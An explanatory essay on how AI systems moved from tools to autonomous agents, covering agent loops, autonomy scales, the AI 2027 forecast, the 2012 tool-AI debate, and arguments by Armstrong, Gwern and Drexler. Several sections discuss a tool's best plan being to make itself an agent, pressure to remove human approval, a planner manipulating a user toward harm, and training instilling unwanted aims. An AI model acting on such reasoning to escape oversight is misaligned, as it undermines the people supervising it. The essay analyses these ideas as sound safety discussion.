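# From AI tool to autonomous agent: how forecasting scenarios describe the change, and how it has gone so far

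## How a tool that answers differs from an agent that acts

An AI tool returns information or a proposed plan and leaves every action to a person. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out its own actions with little supervision. The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued in 2012 that tools would be safer to build than agents. The distinction became practical with large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Most people first used these models as tools, through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. During 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and its competitors increasingly sold them as agents that write software, browse the web and operate computers.

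Forecasters had expected a change of this kind but disagreed about how fast it would come and how far it would go. The most detailed account is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story about the coming years, with dates for its events, that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. Comparing such a story with what has happened requires some care with the word "agent", because people use it for systems that have little in common.

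### One fault, fixed twice

When software starts failing its tests, the small programs that check whether it behaves as it should, a programmer can paste the error message and the code that seems to be at fault into a chatbot. The model returns an explanation and a corrected version. The programmer still has to paste the correction into the right file, run the tests again and bring any new error back to the chat. If the fault is in a file that the programmer never pasted, the model can't read that file to find it.

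An agent can start from an instruction as short as "fix the failing tests". *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, describes six steps that follow. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches the project for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. If something still fails, it starts another round from the new error output. Anthropic groups the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that these phases blend. A question about the code may need only the first, while a repair cycles through all three repeatedly. The agent finds the relevant files without being told which to open, chooses each step based on what the previous one turned up, and can take dozens of actions for one request.

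Asked to book a trip, a chatbot proposes flights and a hotel, while an agent opens the airline's site, compares fares, fills in the forms, pays, and checks that the confirmation has arrived. The traveller can check the chatbot's itinerary for mistakes before paying, but if the agent makes a mistake, the traveller may already have lost the fare.

An agent runs on a simpler loop than its behaviour suggests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's machine combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt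 and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a message that contains no tool call, and control returns to the user.

On each pass, the model takes in text and produces text, as it does in a chat window. In an agent, a program also executes some of that output and feeds the results back to the model. Bolin points out that the main product of such a run is often the changed code on the user's machine, and the closing message just marks the end.

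### What turns a language model into an agent

Engineers call the surrounding program a scaffold or a harness. It supplies the loop and the tools for reading and editing files, running commands, searching the web, and contacting other services. Anthropic notes that without tools, its model Claude can only respond with text. An engineer can enable the system to spend money by adding a payment service to its tools, without changing the model.

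The scaffold also handles most of the agent's memory. The model does not retain the conversation between calls, so the scaffold resends the history each time, and the history grows with every tool call. Each model has a context window, the maximum amount of text that one call can hold, counting input and output together. Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls in one turn could exhaust it. Before that happens, the scaffold compacts the history by replacing it with a shorter version, which loses some information. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a session can get lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that loads at the start of every session. Claude Code also saves notes as it works and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, next time. An agent on a long job therefore works partly from a shortened record of what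 it has already done.

A scaffold lets a model act over many steps but doesn't make it good at doing so. Companies train models for that with reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The learner's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, over a run of n steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the language model as the policy. For a coding agent, the state is roughly the text in the prompt so far, an action is the model's next output, and the environment is the computer on which the scaffold executes that output.

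Suppose the task is again to fix the failing tests. The model attempts the repair many times. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the model to make the outputs in the successful attempts more probable. This method suits programming because attempts can be scored automatically. It is much harder to write an automatic check for a good business strategy.

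Companies trained chatbots with reinforcement learning too, but *Agent-R1* (2025) notes that the earlier methods focused largely on single responses or short stretches of reasoning. Their rewards came from human judgements of answers or from automatic checks. In agentic training, the model acts over many rounds, uses tools and has to adapt to the results. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that the agent usually sees only part of its environment, which also changes while it works. Training over many steps also creates the credit assignment problem. If a single score arrives after forty steps, it is not obvious which steps earned it, and a lucky attempt can reinforce bad habits along with good ones.

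### Several properties under one word

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges. Its working definition is an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. This makes agents easier to count but leaves out most of what people hope for or fear from them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven influential definitions from computer science. Michael Wooldridge's, from 1999, covers any computer system that acts autonomously to meet its "design objectives". Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's, from 1997, requires an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda". A spam filter arguably meets Wooldridge's definition, but few people would say it has an agenda of its own.

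The distinction between a tool and an agent combines at least five properties. One is the length of task a system can finish from a single instruction before it goes astray. Researchers express this as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for the same work, not how long the agent itself runs. Another is the ability to act on the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them, though the advice might be identical. A third is breadth of goal, which ranges from playing a single board game to doing anything an office worker might have to do.

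Freedom from approval can be little more than a setting. Claude Code has several permission modes, and a user can switch between them with a keystroke. In plan mode the agent explores the project and proposes changes without editing the source files, which is close to tool AI. In manual mode it asks before each file edit and command. Under the most permissive settings it proceeds without asking. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. That figure can rise without any improvement in the model. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers, so the rise doesn't show that people stop paying attention. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic has since made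 an intermediate mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal, in which a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

The last property, having aims of its own, is the hardest to observe. An agent with this property would pursue something that neither its user nor its developer asked for. AI 2027 suggests that training could produce the beginnings of such aims. An agent that understands its task clearly is more likely to succeed, so training may give it a "drive" to understand things clearly, and perhaps another to present its results in the best light. This is conjecture about what happens inside a network. An agent's tools and permissions don't show whether it has aims of its own, and developers mostly have to infer a model's aims from its behaviour.

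A system can be high on one of these properties and low on another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can barely affect the world, but it is highly autonomous if it runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums unsupervised. An agent that has a browser, a file system and the ability to run code, but stops to consult its user before going further, has far more reach and less autonomy. Anthropic's usage data contain real cases of the same split. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude's ratings of automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while its ratings of moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

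### Two published scales

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left to the user. They vary only how the developer has arranged the work, and keep the same model, tools and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and they divide the work. The agent might read reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's share at any moment. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent leads, and asks the user which literature deserves a closer look or whether its sources are reliable. The user can comment and pause the work but may have no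 way to take it over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, for instance at a login screen, or when a consequential action needs the user's approval. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity log during the work and receives a finished report with figures. The user's only control is an emergency off-switch.

The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. This is clearly right for very capable models, which a developer can hold at level 1, but it is less convincing for weak ones. A weak agent can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task, as Feng and colleagues point out, but it will mostly fail if left alone on a long, open-ended one. Their proposal for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator would first run the agent with no help, then add approvals, then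 consultation and so on, until the agent reached some threshold of success, and would assign the level according to the least help it needed. An agent built to work entirely alone would be rated below level 5 if it could not reach the threshold without help.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, nonetheless adopts Feng's five levels and traces the idea back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists Feng's roles alongside an older scale by Morris and colleagues. The two can be confused because the "consultant" is the human in Feng's scale, but in the older one it is an AI that waits for a human to invoke it.

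Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems on four dimensions, each running from 0 to 5. The *autonomy* scale, adapted from the levels of driving automation, runs from complete dependence on whoever directs the system (0) to no oversight (5). *Efficacy* depends on how much a system can change and whether it acts in a simulation, in the real world through a human intermediary, or directly in the physical world. Comprehensive control of a simulation scores 3, and so does a narrow range of actions in the physical world. *Goal complexity* rises from a single direct goal to balancing many subgoals, and *generality* rises from one task to every mental task that humans perform.

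| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car scores higher than the chatbot on everything except generality, where it scores lower because it can only drive. The two middle rows come closest to showing the change from tool to agent. Autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity each go up by one, and generality stays the same. Some of that difference comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet being a better model, not just from its tools. ChatGPT-3.5 cannot act online, but it still scores above zero on efficacy because its answers influence what people think and do.

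These scores are the two researchers' judgements, and they describe their efficacy ratings as heuristics. More seriously, neither scale separately records whether a system has aims of its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come nearest at the top level of goal complexity, where a system generates its own goals, but a system reaches that level only if it can also do everything on the levels below. A mediocre agent with an unwanted aim would be hard to place on either scale, though much of the plot of AI 2027 depends on unwanted aims.

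### What a scenario forecast claims

A scenario forecast is a dated, concrete story of one possible future, detailed enough for readers to check later. A probability estimate, such as a 50% chance of some milestone by 2031, combines the chances of every route to that milestone and need not describe any of them. A scenario follows a single route, and each detail it adds makes the whole story less likely to be right. If a story contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

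In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk research, Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's main authors, discusses the trade-off between detail and plausibility. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. For large questions such as timing, government involvement and whether the AIs would share human goals, they tried to write what they thought most likely, and elsewhere they forced themselves to be specific. Lifland recalls giving the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being correct. An error in a detail of that kind is weak evidence against the forecast, much weaker than an error in the pace or order of events.

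The AI Futures Project favors concrete scenarios, arguing that claims about the future are often too vague to test and that concrete ones let people work out years later who was right. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* makes a related argument that many policy proposals stop seeming workable once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. Scenario planning is an older, related method with a different purpose. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes how planners evaluate a strategy across several plausible futures without relying heavily on any one of them.

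Writing a story step by step also distorts it. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who writes down the most likely outcome each month will always leave it out, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. Stories written this way contain too few surprises, and Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably does too.

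This smoothness affects the forecast dates. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that represents only its author's views, compares it to building projects, which are scheduled as if each step will go normally and then overrun. Surprises can speed AI up, but a war, a firm regulation or a collapse in the supply of chips could delay it by more than any lucky breakthrough could advance it. The probabilities therefore have a long tail on the late side, and the most likely year (the mode) comes before the year by which the chance reaches 50% (the median).

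For example, suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 45% spread over later decades and "never". The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of that year is only 23%, and the running total does not pass 50% until 2030. The forecaster could therefore honestly set a scenario in 2027 while thinking the milestone will probably not arrive by then.

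The real figures had a similar shape. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when the scenario came out. AGI here means roughly an AI as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work. Lifland's median was 2031. The MIRI essay reports that the curves on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold peaked in or near the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031.

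Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the writing began, but it moved later during drafting. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about one future in five would go at least that quickly. Several newspapers later compared that most likely year with a newer median and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. But Kokotajlo's median had already been 2028, which meant he thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

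## 2012–2019: the argument over whether advanced AI would stay a tool

The argument began when GiveWell, after repeated requests, evaluated the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), a charity that worked on the danger of an AI far more intelligent than humans. The institute expected such an AI to have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and to reshape the world to maximize that score. It wanted to work out a "Friendly" function, one in reasonable harmony with what people want, before anyone built the AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the charity. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the function, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute was ignoring a safer design.

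### Google Maps as the model for general AI

Google Maps compares possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky pointed out that the software plans routes far better than he does and still has no reason to trick him, because it isn't trying to maximise anything by getting him to take its advice. He thought a general AI could work the same way, and wrote the difference out as two procedures:

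- A tool calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including A, its likely effects along the way, and other actions that score well.
- An agent calculates the same A from the same P and D, and then executes it.

For a car journey, P might be an early arrival and D the map and the traffic reports. A tool would display the route it calculated, whereas an agent would drive it. Programmers can build either one whenever they can separate the calculation from what the program does with the result. IBM's quiz program Watson spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores.

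Karnofsky concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", partly because practically all existing software could run as a tool. His other reason was that intelligence seemed to him to involve listing and scoring possible actions before taking any of them, though he said he was not highly confident of this.

Karnofsky responded to three arguments that advanced AI would be an agent rather than a tool. The first was that general AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would inevitably be an agent. He replied that programmers could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. The second was that a tool would have to go out and collect data to score its options. He replied that a tool could work from the data it had and, if it needed more, recommend collecting more and explain why. The third was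 that teams racing for power would choose agents. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would hardly slow down to apply the institute's safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

He described tool mode as a way of experimenting towards a safe agent, which is a more modest claim than "AI will stay a tool". He expected people to stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked without review, much as Claude Code's users tend to do.

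### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He first argued that a tool would not make the institute's work unnecessary. Whether or not a superhuman planner acts on its plans, he argued, its builders have to give it a model of the world and specify who the user is in that model and what the user wants. He compared thinking that his field's skills applied only to agents with thinking that an expert in optimising orange sales would be useless to a banana company.

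Yudkowsky's main objection was that "show me a plan" is harder to program than it sounds. Karnofsky had once sketched the tool as a short program that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the action with the highest score. No program can go through every action, even in a small puzzle with known rules such as the Rubik's cube, which was Yudkowsky's example. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer, although checking a given solution is trivial. A planner for real-world problems has to take shortcuts, so its answer depends on which plans those shortcuts lead it to consider as well as on what the user asked for.

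Yudkowsky counted four parts of the proposal that nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, searching for plans without trying them all, and explaining the result. Safety depends heavily on the explanation because the user relies on it to check the plan. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn has to move, the true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted.

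Programmers could reward plans that users understand, but then the program is also optimising its effect on the user. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will die soon and gives the report's reliability as 99.999%. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which removes the disease at no cost and makes the report accurate.

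Yudkowsky also denied that software is naturally a tool. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. People mostly notice the small part of software that interacts with them. These examples weaken Karnofsky's evidence more than his conclusion. A car's stability control acts alone, but only within a narrow range that engineers have tested, which is very different from planning across every subject. Yudkowsky added that the best-known thinkers about AI had not settled on tools as the obvious safe design, so he thought it unfair to call the institute negligent for not discussing them. Finally, he argued that judging whether any such design is safe takes years of specialised study, so some people should do it full-time.

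The two men continued in the comments, using AIXI as a test case. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which predicts its inputs and picks actions to maximise its reward. Karnofsky suggested that a workable approximation could print its plan instead of carrying it out. People would ask about the plan's effects, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's models of the world need not contain anything a person would recognise. He added that questions about effects are hard to answer because every plan has countless effects, and the program must pick out the ones people care about. For example, two plans might both get his grandmother out of a burning house, but only one of them might save her music collection.

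Karnofsky answered that the makers of Google Maps had overcome such difficulties with a good interface. Yudkowsky called such arguments "reference class tennis", in which each player picks the past cases that suit him. He gave his own example, the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms and was far harder to interpret than a route on a map. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers could understand well enough why it made its recommendations.

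Language models have since shown that each of them was partly right. A developer can still separate Karnofsky's two steps in a coding agent by removing the second, without retraining the model. But the first step produces a neural network's output rather than a list of actions and scores that a user can inspect, and any explanation is more output from the same network.

### The best plan may be to use the tool as an agent

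In the simplest version of Karnofsky's picture, a user asks a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering, the tool lists "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases", and the user picks the second. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, objected that real entries would read more like "fund that research lab, send this email to this politician". Nobody could tell what such steps would lead to, so everyone would depend on the tool's summary. The criteria for a good summary would then need as much care as the Friendly utility function they were meant to replace. People couldn't choose the criteria by comparing sample summaries either, because they wouldn't know what the samples summarized.

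Armstrong did find that tools had one advantage, which was that their users could stop partway through a plan. If the plan were to kill named people one after another, the users would become suspicious after the first two and stop, whereas an agent would carry on. But this also means the plans most likely to succeed are ones nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He rated the tool slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

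Two years later, Armstrong (2014) condensed the problem into a few sentences in *Tools want to become agents*. He assumed that a tool must find the best plan for some goal using only its owner's resources, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is itself one of those resources, and probably the most effective. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool becomes more intelligent. This may not be explicit in the plan, which might involve copying the tool's software into an agent, or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

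Commenters complained that he had not defined when a tool becomes an agent. One argued that a tool told to do some finite task and stop would not create an agent to pursue the task indefinitely, just as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop restricts the tool but not what the plan contains.

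Armstrong's argument holds if the search covers plans that use the tool itself, and if the scoring doesn't penalise them. Google Maps doesn't meet the first condition, because its only options are routes. A general planner probably would, unless its designers excluded such plans. Despite the title, the tool doesn't need to want anything; it only has to rank plans. People can also have the same idea without the tool suggesting it. For example, a manager whose tool plans better than the staff may decide to let it carry out the plans.

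### The economic argument: a person in the loop is slow and costly

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, a writer who publishes as Gwern, explains why many managers would make that choice. It argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, and that agents will be more intelligent than tools. The two arguments rest on different evidence.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person's approvals take up a share h of the total time, and the AI's part becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

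1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times faster. However large k becomes, the result stays below 1/h. Gwern gives the example of a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay, so that no improvement to the program can ever make the whole process more than twice as fast.

Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. If an AI works for ten hours on a job and a person spends one hour approving its steps, removing the person would save about 9% of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes six minutes, and removing the person would save about 91%.

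Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer proposed moves and the human picked among them. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly winning because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. He thinks overseers also lose their skills, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation, and that scale makes oversight harder. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and he saw signs that those it had were beginning to approve decisions without scrutiny. More generally, he argues that customers want results, just as people who ask for directions want to arrive and would rather not drive.

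The argument assumes that delay does more harm than the mistakes a person would catch. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost it more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. He finds this unsurprising, since no profitable firm in that business could keep enough people in the loop to intervene in time. But Amdahl's law measures only time, and a slow overseer may be well worth having if a single error can ruin the company. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

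If he is right, approval should disappear first where decisions are frequent and mistakes are easy to find and undo, and last where decisions are rare and irreversible. Programming should be among the early cases, because tests catch many errors and a user can usually restore the previous version.

### The technical argument: choosing makes an AI better at learning

Gwern's second argument would matter even if human approval were instant and free. He opens it with what he calls a "trivial proof". An agent can decline to act and simply report, so it can do everything a tool can. Let T be the strategies available to a tool, A the larger set available to an agent, and V(π) the performance of a strategy π. Since A contains all of T,

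max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible strategies, which training may not find. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. V also has to include everything people care about. If it measures only success at the task, the system that scores higher may also be more dangerous.

Most of Gwern's evidence is a survey of machine learning research, arranged by where systems make choices. While producing an answer, a neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on (a mechanism called attention) and how long to keep computing. During training, a program can choose which examples to learn from next and how strongly to adjust the network after each one. Programs can also request new data, design the network's layers, or run experiments in the outside world. He reports that at all these levels,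 systems that make such choices themselves tend to outperform systems whose designers made the choices in advance.

A toy problem shows how much a program can gain by choosing the data it learns from. Suppose the points on a line from 0 to 1 belong to one class below some unknown threshold and to another class above it, and the program has to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If the points are picked at random, it needs roughly a thousand labels. If it can choose the points, ten labels are enough, because it can get the label of the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeat. For a permitted error ε, choosing the points reduces the number of labels needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

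Some skills are almost impossible to learn from a passive record. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a data set of random movements contains almost no successes. A robot can make progress if it tries its best guess, sees how close it came and adjusts. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then played against itself, which raised it from professional to superhuman strength and took it into positions that the human games never contained. Gwern admits that such methods are harder to implement, can require much more computation and sometimes use data less efficiently, but he expects them to work better in the end as computers and data sets grow.

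But he uses "action" for very different things. Attention is part of the language models behind ordinary chatbots, which are tools in Karnofsky's sense. A program that searches for better network designs does its work before release, and the resulting product may only sort photographs. AlphaGo made its choices in games against itself, but it could still have advised a human player. The survey is good evidence that AI developers will build a great deal of choice into training, but weaker evidence that the finished product has to act on the world, except in tasks where checking an answer requires acting, such as running a program to see if it works.

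Language models are also evidence against the strongest version of the argument. They gained much of their ability by predicting text that people had already written, the kind of passive learning Gwern expected to fall behind. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to turn these models into agents, as he would have predicted, but this training adds to the passive learning rather than replacing it. Gwern had regarded the danger of agent-like processes inside a tool as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text.

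### Drexler's alternative: many services and no agent in charge

Eric Drexler accepted that AI would become superintelligent and automate its own development, but he didn't think this required a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job. His standard example is a translation system. It might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it takes in one text and produces another, and optimising it for quality and efficiency would focus its computation on that task.

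General ability belongs to the whole collection of services, some of which develop new services. Drexler reasons that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including those that make up AI research. Some systems build others and the finished products remain stable, so this doesn't require any program to rewrite itself. Agents still exist, but as products with limited jobs, such as self-driving cars. A fleet of N cars gathers experience N times as fast as a single car. A central developer uses that experience to train the software for all of them, so the training cost per car falls to 1/N of the cost for a single car.

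This answers much of Gwern's technical argument. A development system can choose its own data, experiments and designs, while the translator it produces only translates. Drexler answers the economic argument by dividing decisions by speed. He expects people to hand over tactical decisions, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, where delay means defeat. Strategic decisions are slower, the stakes are higher and the right criteria are often unclear. For example, American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, although it provides for an immediate response to an attack. An AI good enough to make strategic decisions could instead offer a leader several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could still choose one on instinct.

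Drexler concluded that general-purpose agents that modify themselves offer "no compelling value". He argued that services could do whatever such an agent did, and that developers could test the parts separately and have independent systems criticise one another. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by a reader who had discussed the model with him over several months, called the ideas important but expressed scepticism about many of the conclusions.

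Drexler's case relies heavily on developers combining specialised systems to get broad ability. Language models made this less necessary, because a single model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. A scaffold can then turn that model into an agent, so developers have less reason to avoid general agents than he supposed. His division of decisions also leaves out a large middle group, the thousands of choices that are too small for a company's senior managers to consider but that together amount to its strategy. If agents make most of these choices, the managers may keep their formal authority but lose much of their control.

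Drexler himself conceded that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that services in combination might behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also thought that people would probably build general agents unless someone prevented it, because so many wanted to.

### An attempt to keep score

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, a member of the forum where Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued asked who had been right (*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, 2023). One commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the generative AI boom so early, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because developers were already turning these systems into agents as fast as they could, for the economic value.

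The discussion also covered an example from a 2017 talk, in which an AI told to fill a cauldron might flood the room to make sure the cauldron is full. A commenter observed that ChatGPT usually interprets requests with common sense, and expected a robot running on a similar model to fill the cauldron and stop if asked. Someone else attributed this common sense to training by imitation, which teaches a model what people mean by an instruction and has little to do with Karnofsky's inspectable scores or the institute's utility function.

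Most of the original claims contain something that events can test and something that they can't:

| Claim | What events can test | What is too vague to score |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: tools are the default picture of general AI | Whether the first widely used general systems were tools. They were, as chatbots | "Default" might mean the first form, the most common form or the one to assume without evidence |
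| Yudkowsky: tools have hidden dangers and are not the obvious design | Whether people can follow an AI's reasons. With neural networks they mostly can't | How often the dangers would appear, and how severe they would be |
| Armstrong: a tool's best plan is to become an agent | What a planner recommends when its options include using itself | How intelligent the tool must be, and what counts as becoming an agent |
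| Gwern: agents win economically | Whether businesses replace tools with agents | How soon and how widely, given that law or fear might stop them |
| Gwern: agents are more intelligent | Whether a system does better at a task when it can act | Which systems to compare, when the best tool and the best agent may share one model |
| Drexler: general agents add little to services | Whether leaders keep strategic decisions | Where a service with a broad job becomes a general agent |

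Some of the disagreement disappears if one scores the properties of an agent separately instead of giving a single verdict on "tool versus agent". Gwern's economic argument is about AI being able to act and being free to do so without human approval, and commercial agents now have a good deal of both properties. Karnofsky's case for safety depended on the AI having no aims of its own, and even an agent with a web browser and full permissions might have none. Neither man gave a date for his prediction, so the chatbots of 2023 could count as a success for Karnofsky and also as an early stage of what Gwern predicted.

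## 2021–2024: the first scenarios in which chatbots become agents

In August 2021, more than three years before he and others published AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario that put dates on the change from tool to agent. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote what he thought would plausibly happen in 2022, assumed it had happened when he wrote 2023, and did the same for each later year. According to Astral Codex Ten, hardly anyone except researchers and a few hobbyists had used a language model by then, and the models couldn't hold a conversation.

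### Kokotajlo's story and what happened

In the story, companies release fun but erratic chatbots in 2022, and programmers start linking several model calls into systems Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". People dream of an assistant that can respond to "Buy me a USB stick" by comparing prices and reviews and making the purchase. A large bureaucracy would take the user's request and pass it to a smaller one that does the shopping. In 2023 everyone expects such assistants soon, but most of the new apps don't work.

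Some of them start working in 2024, though the excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly. Kokotajlo explains why the models still make poor agents. Each pass through the network is like a snap judgement, so programmers have the model write notes that it reads on later passes. But the model strays from the task and its notes turn into gibberish. A bureaucracy can do impressive things, but on most tasks nobody can get it to do an acceptable job every time.

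In the scenario, developers lose interest in making models bigger in 2025 and instead have them run longer before answering. AI also reaches expert level that year at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray each other. Developers achieve this by building a language model into a larger system and training the whole system with reinforcement learning. The same method produces assistants that finally work for "various serious economic tasks" in 2026. Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots, which also order toothpaste for them and play video games with them.

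| Statement in the story | How specific it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: programmers link model calls into "bureaucracies" | Describes a mechanism, with no measure of its use | Right. Agent scaffolds work this way |
| 2023: everyone expects assistants, but most apps fail | Vague, and fairly safe | Right |
| 2024: models lose the thread on long tasks | Describes the failure, with no error rate | Right, and already visible in 2023 |
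| 2024: chatbots have captured most of their users | Fairly specific | Wrong. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 |
| 2025: developers have models run longer before answering | Gives a direction and a year | Right |
| 2025: AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts | Names the game, the standard and the year | Happened in late 2022, with a qualification |
| 2025–2026: training on games produces useful agents | Names the method | Wrong. Developers used mathematics, coding and web research problems |
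| 2026: assistants work for serious economic tasks | Gives a year, but "work" and "serious" are open to interpretation | Broadly right |
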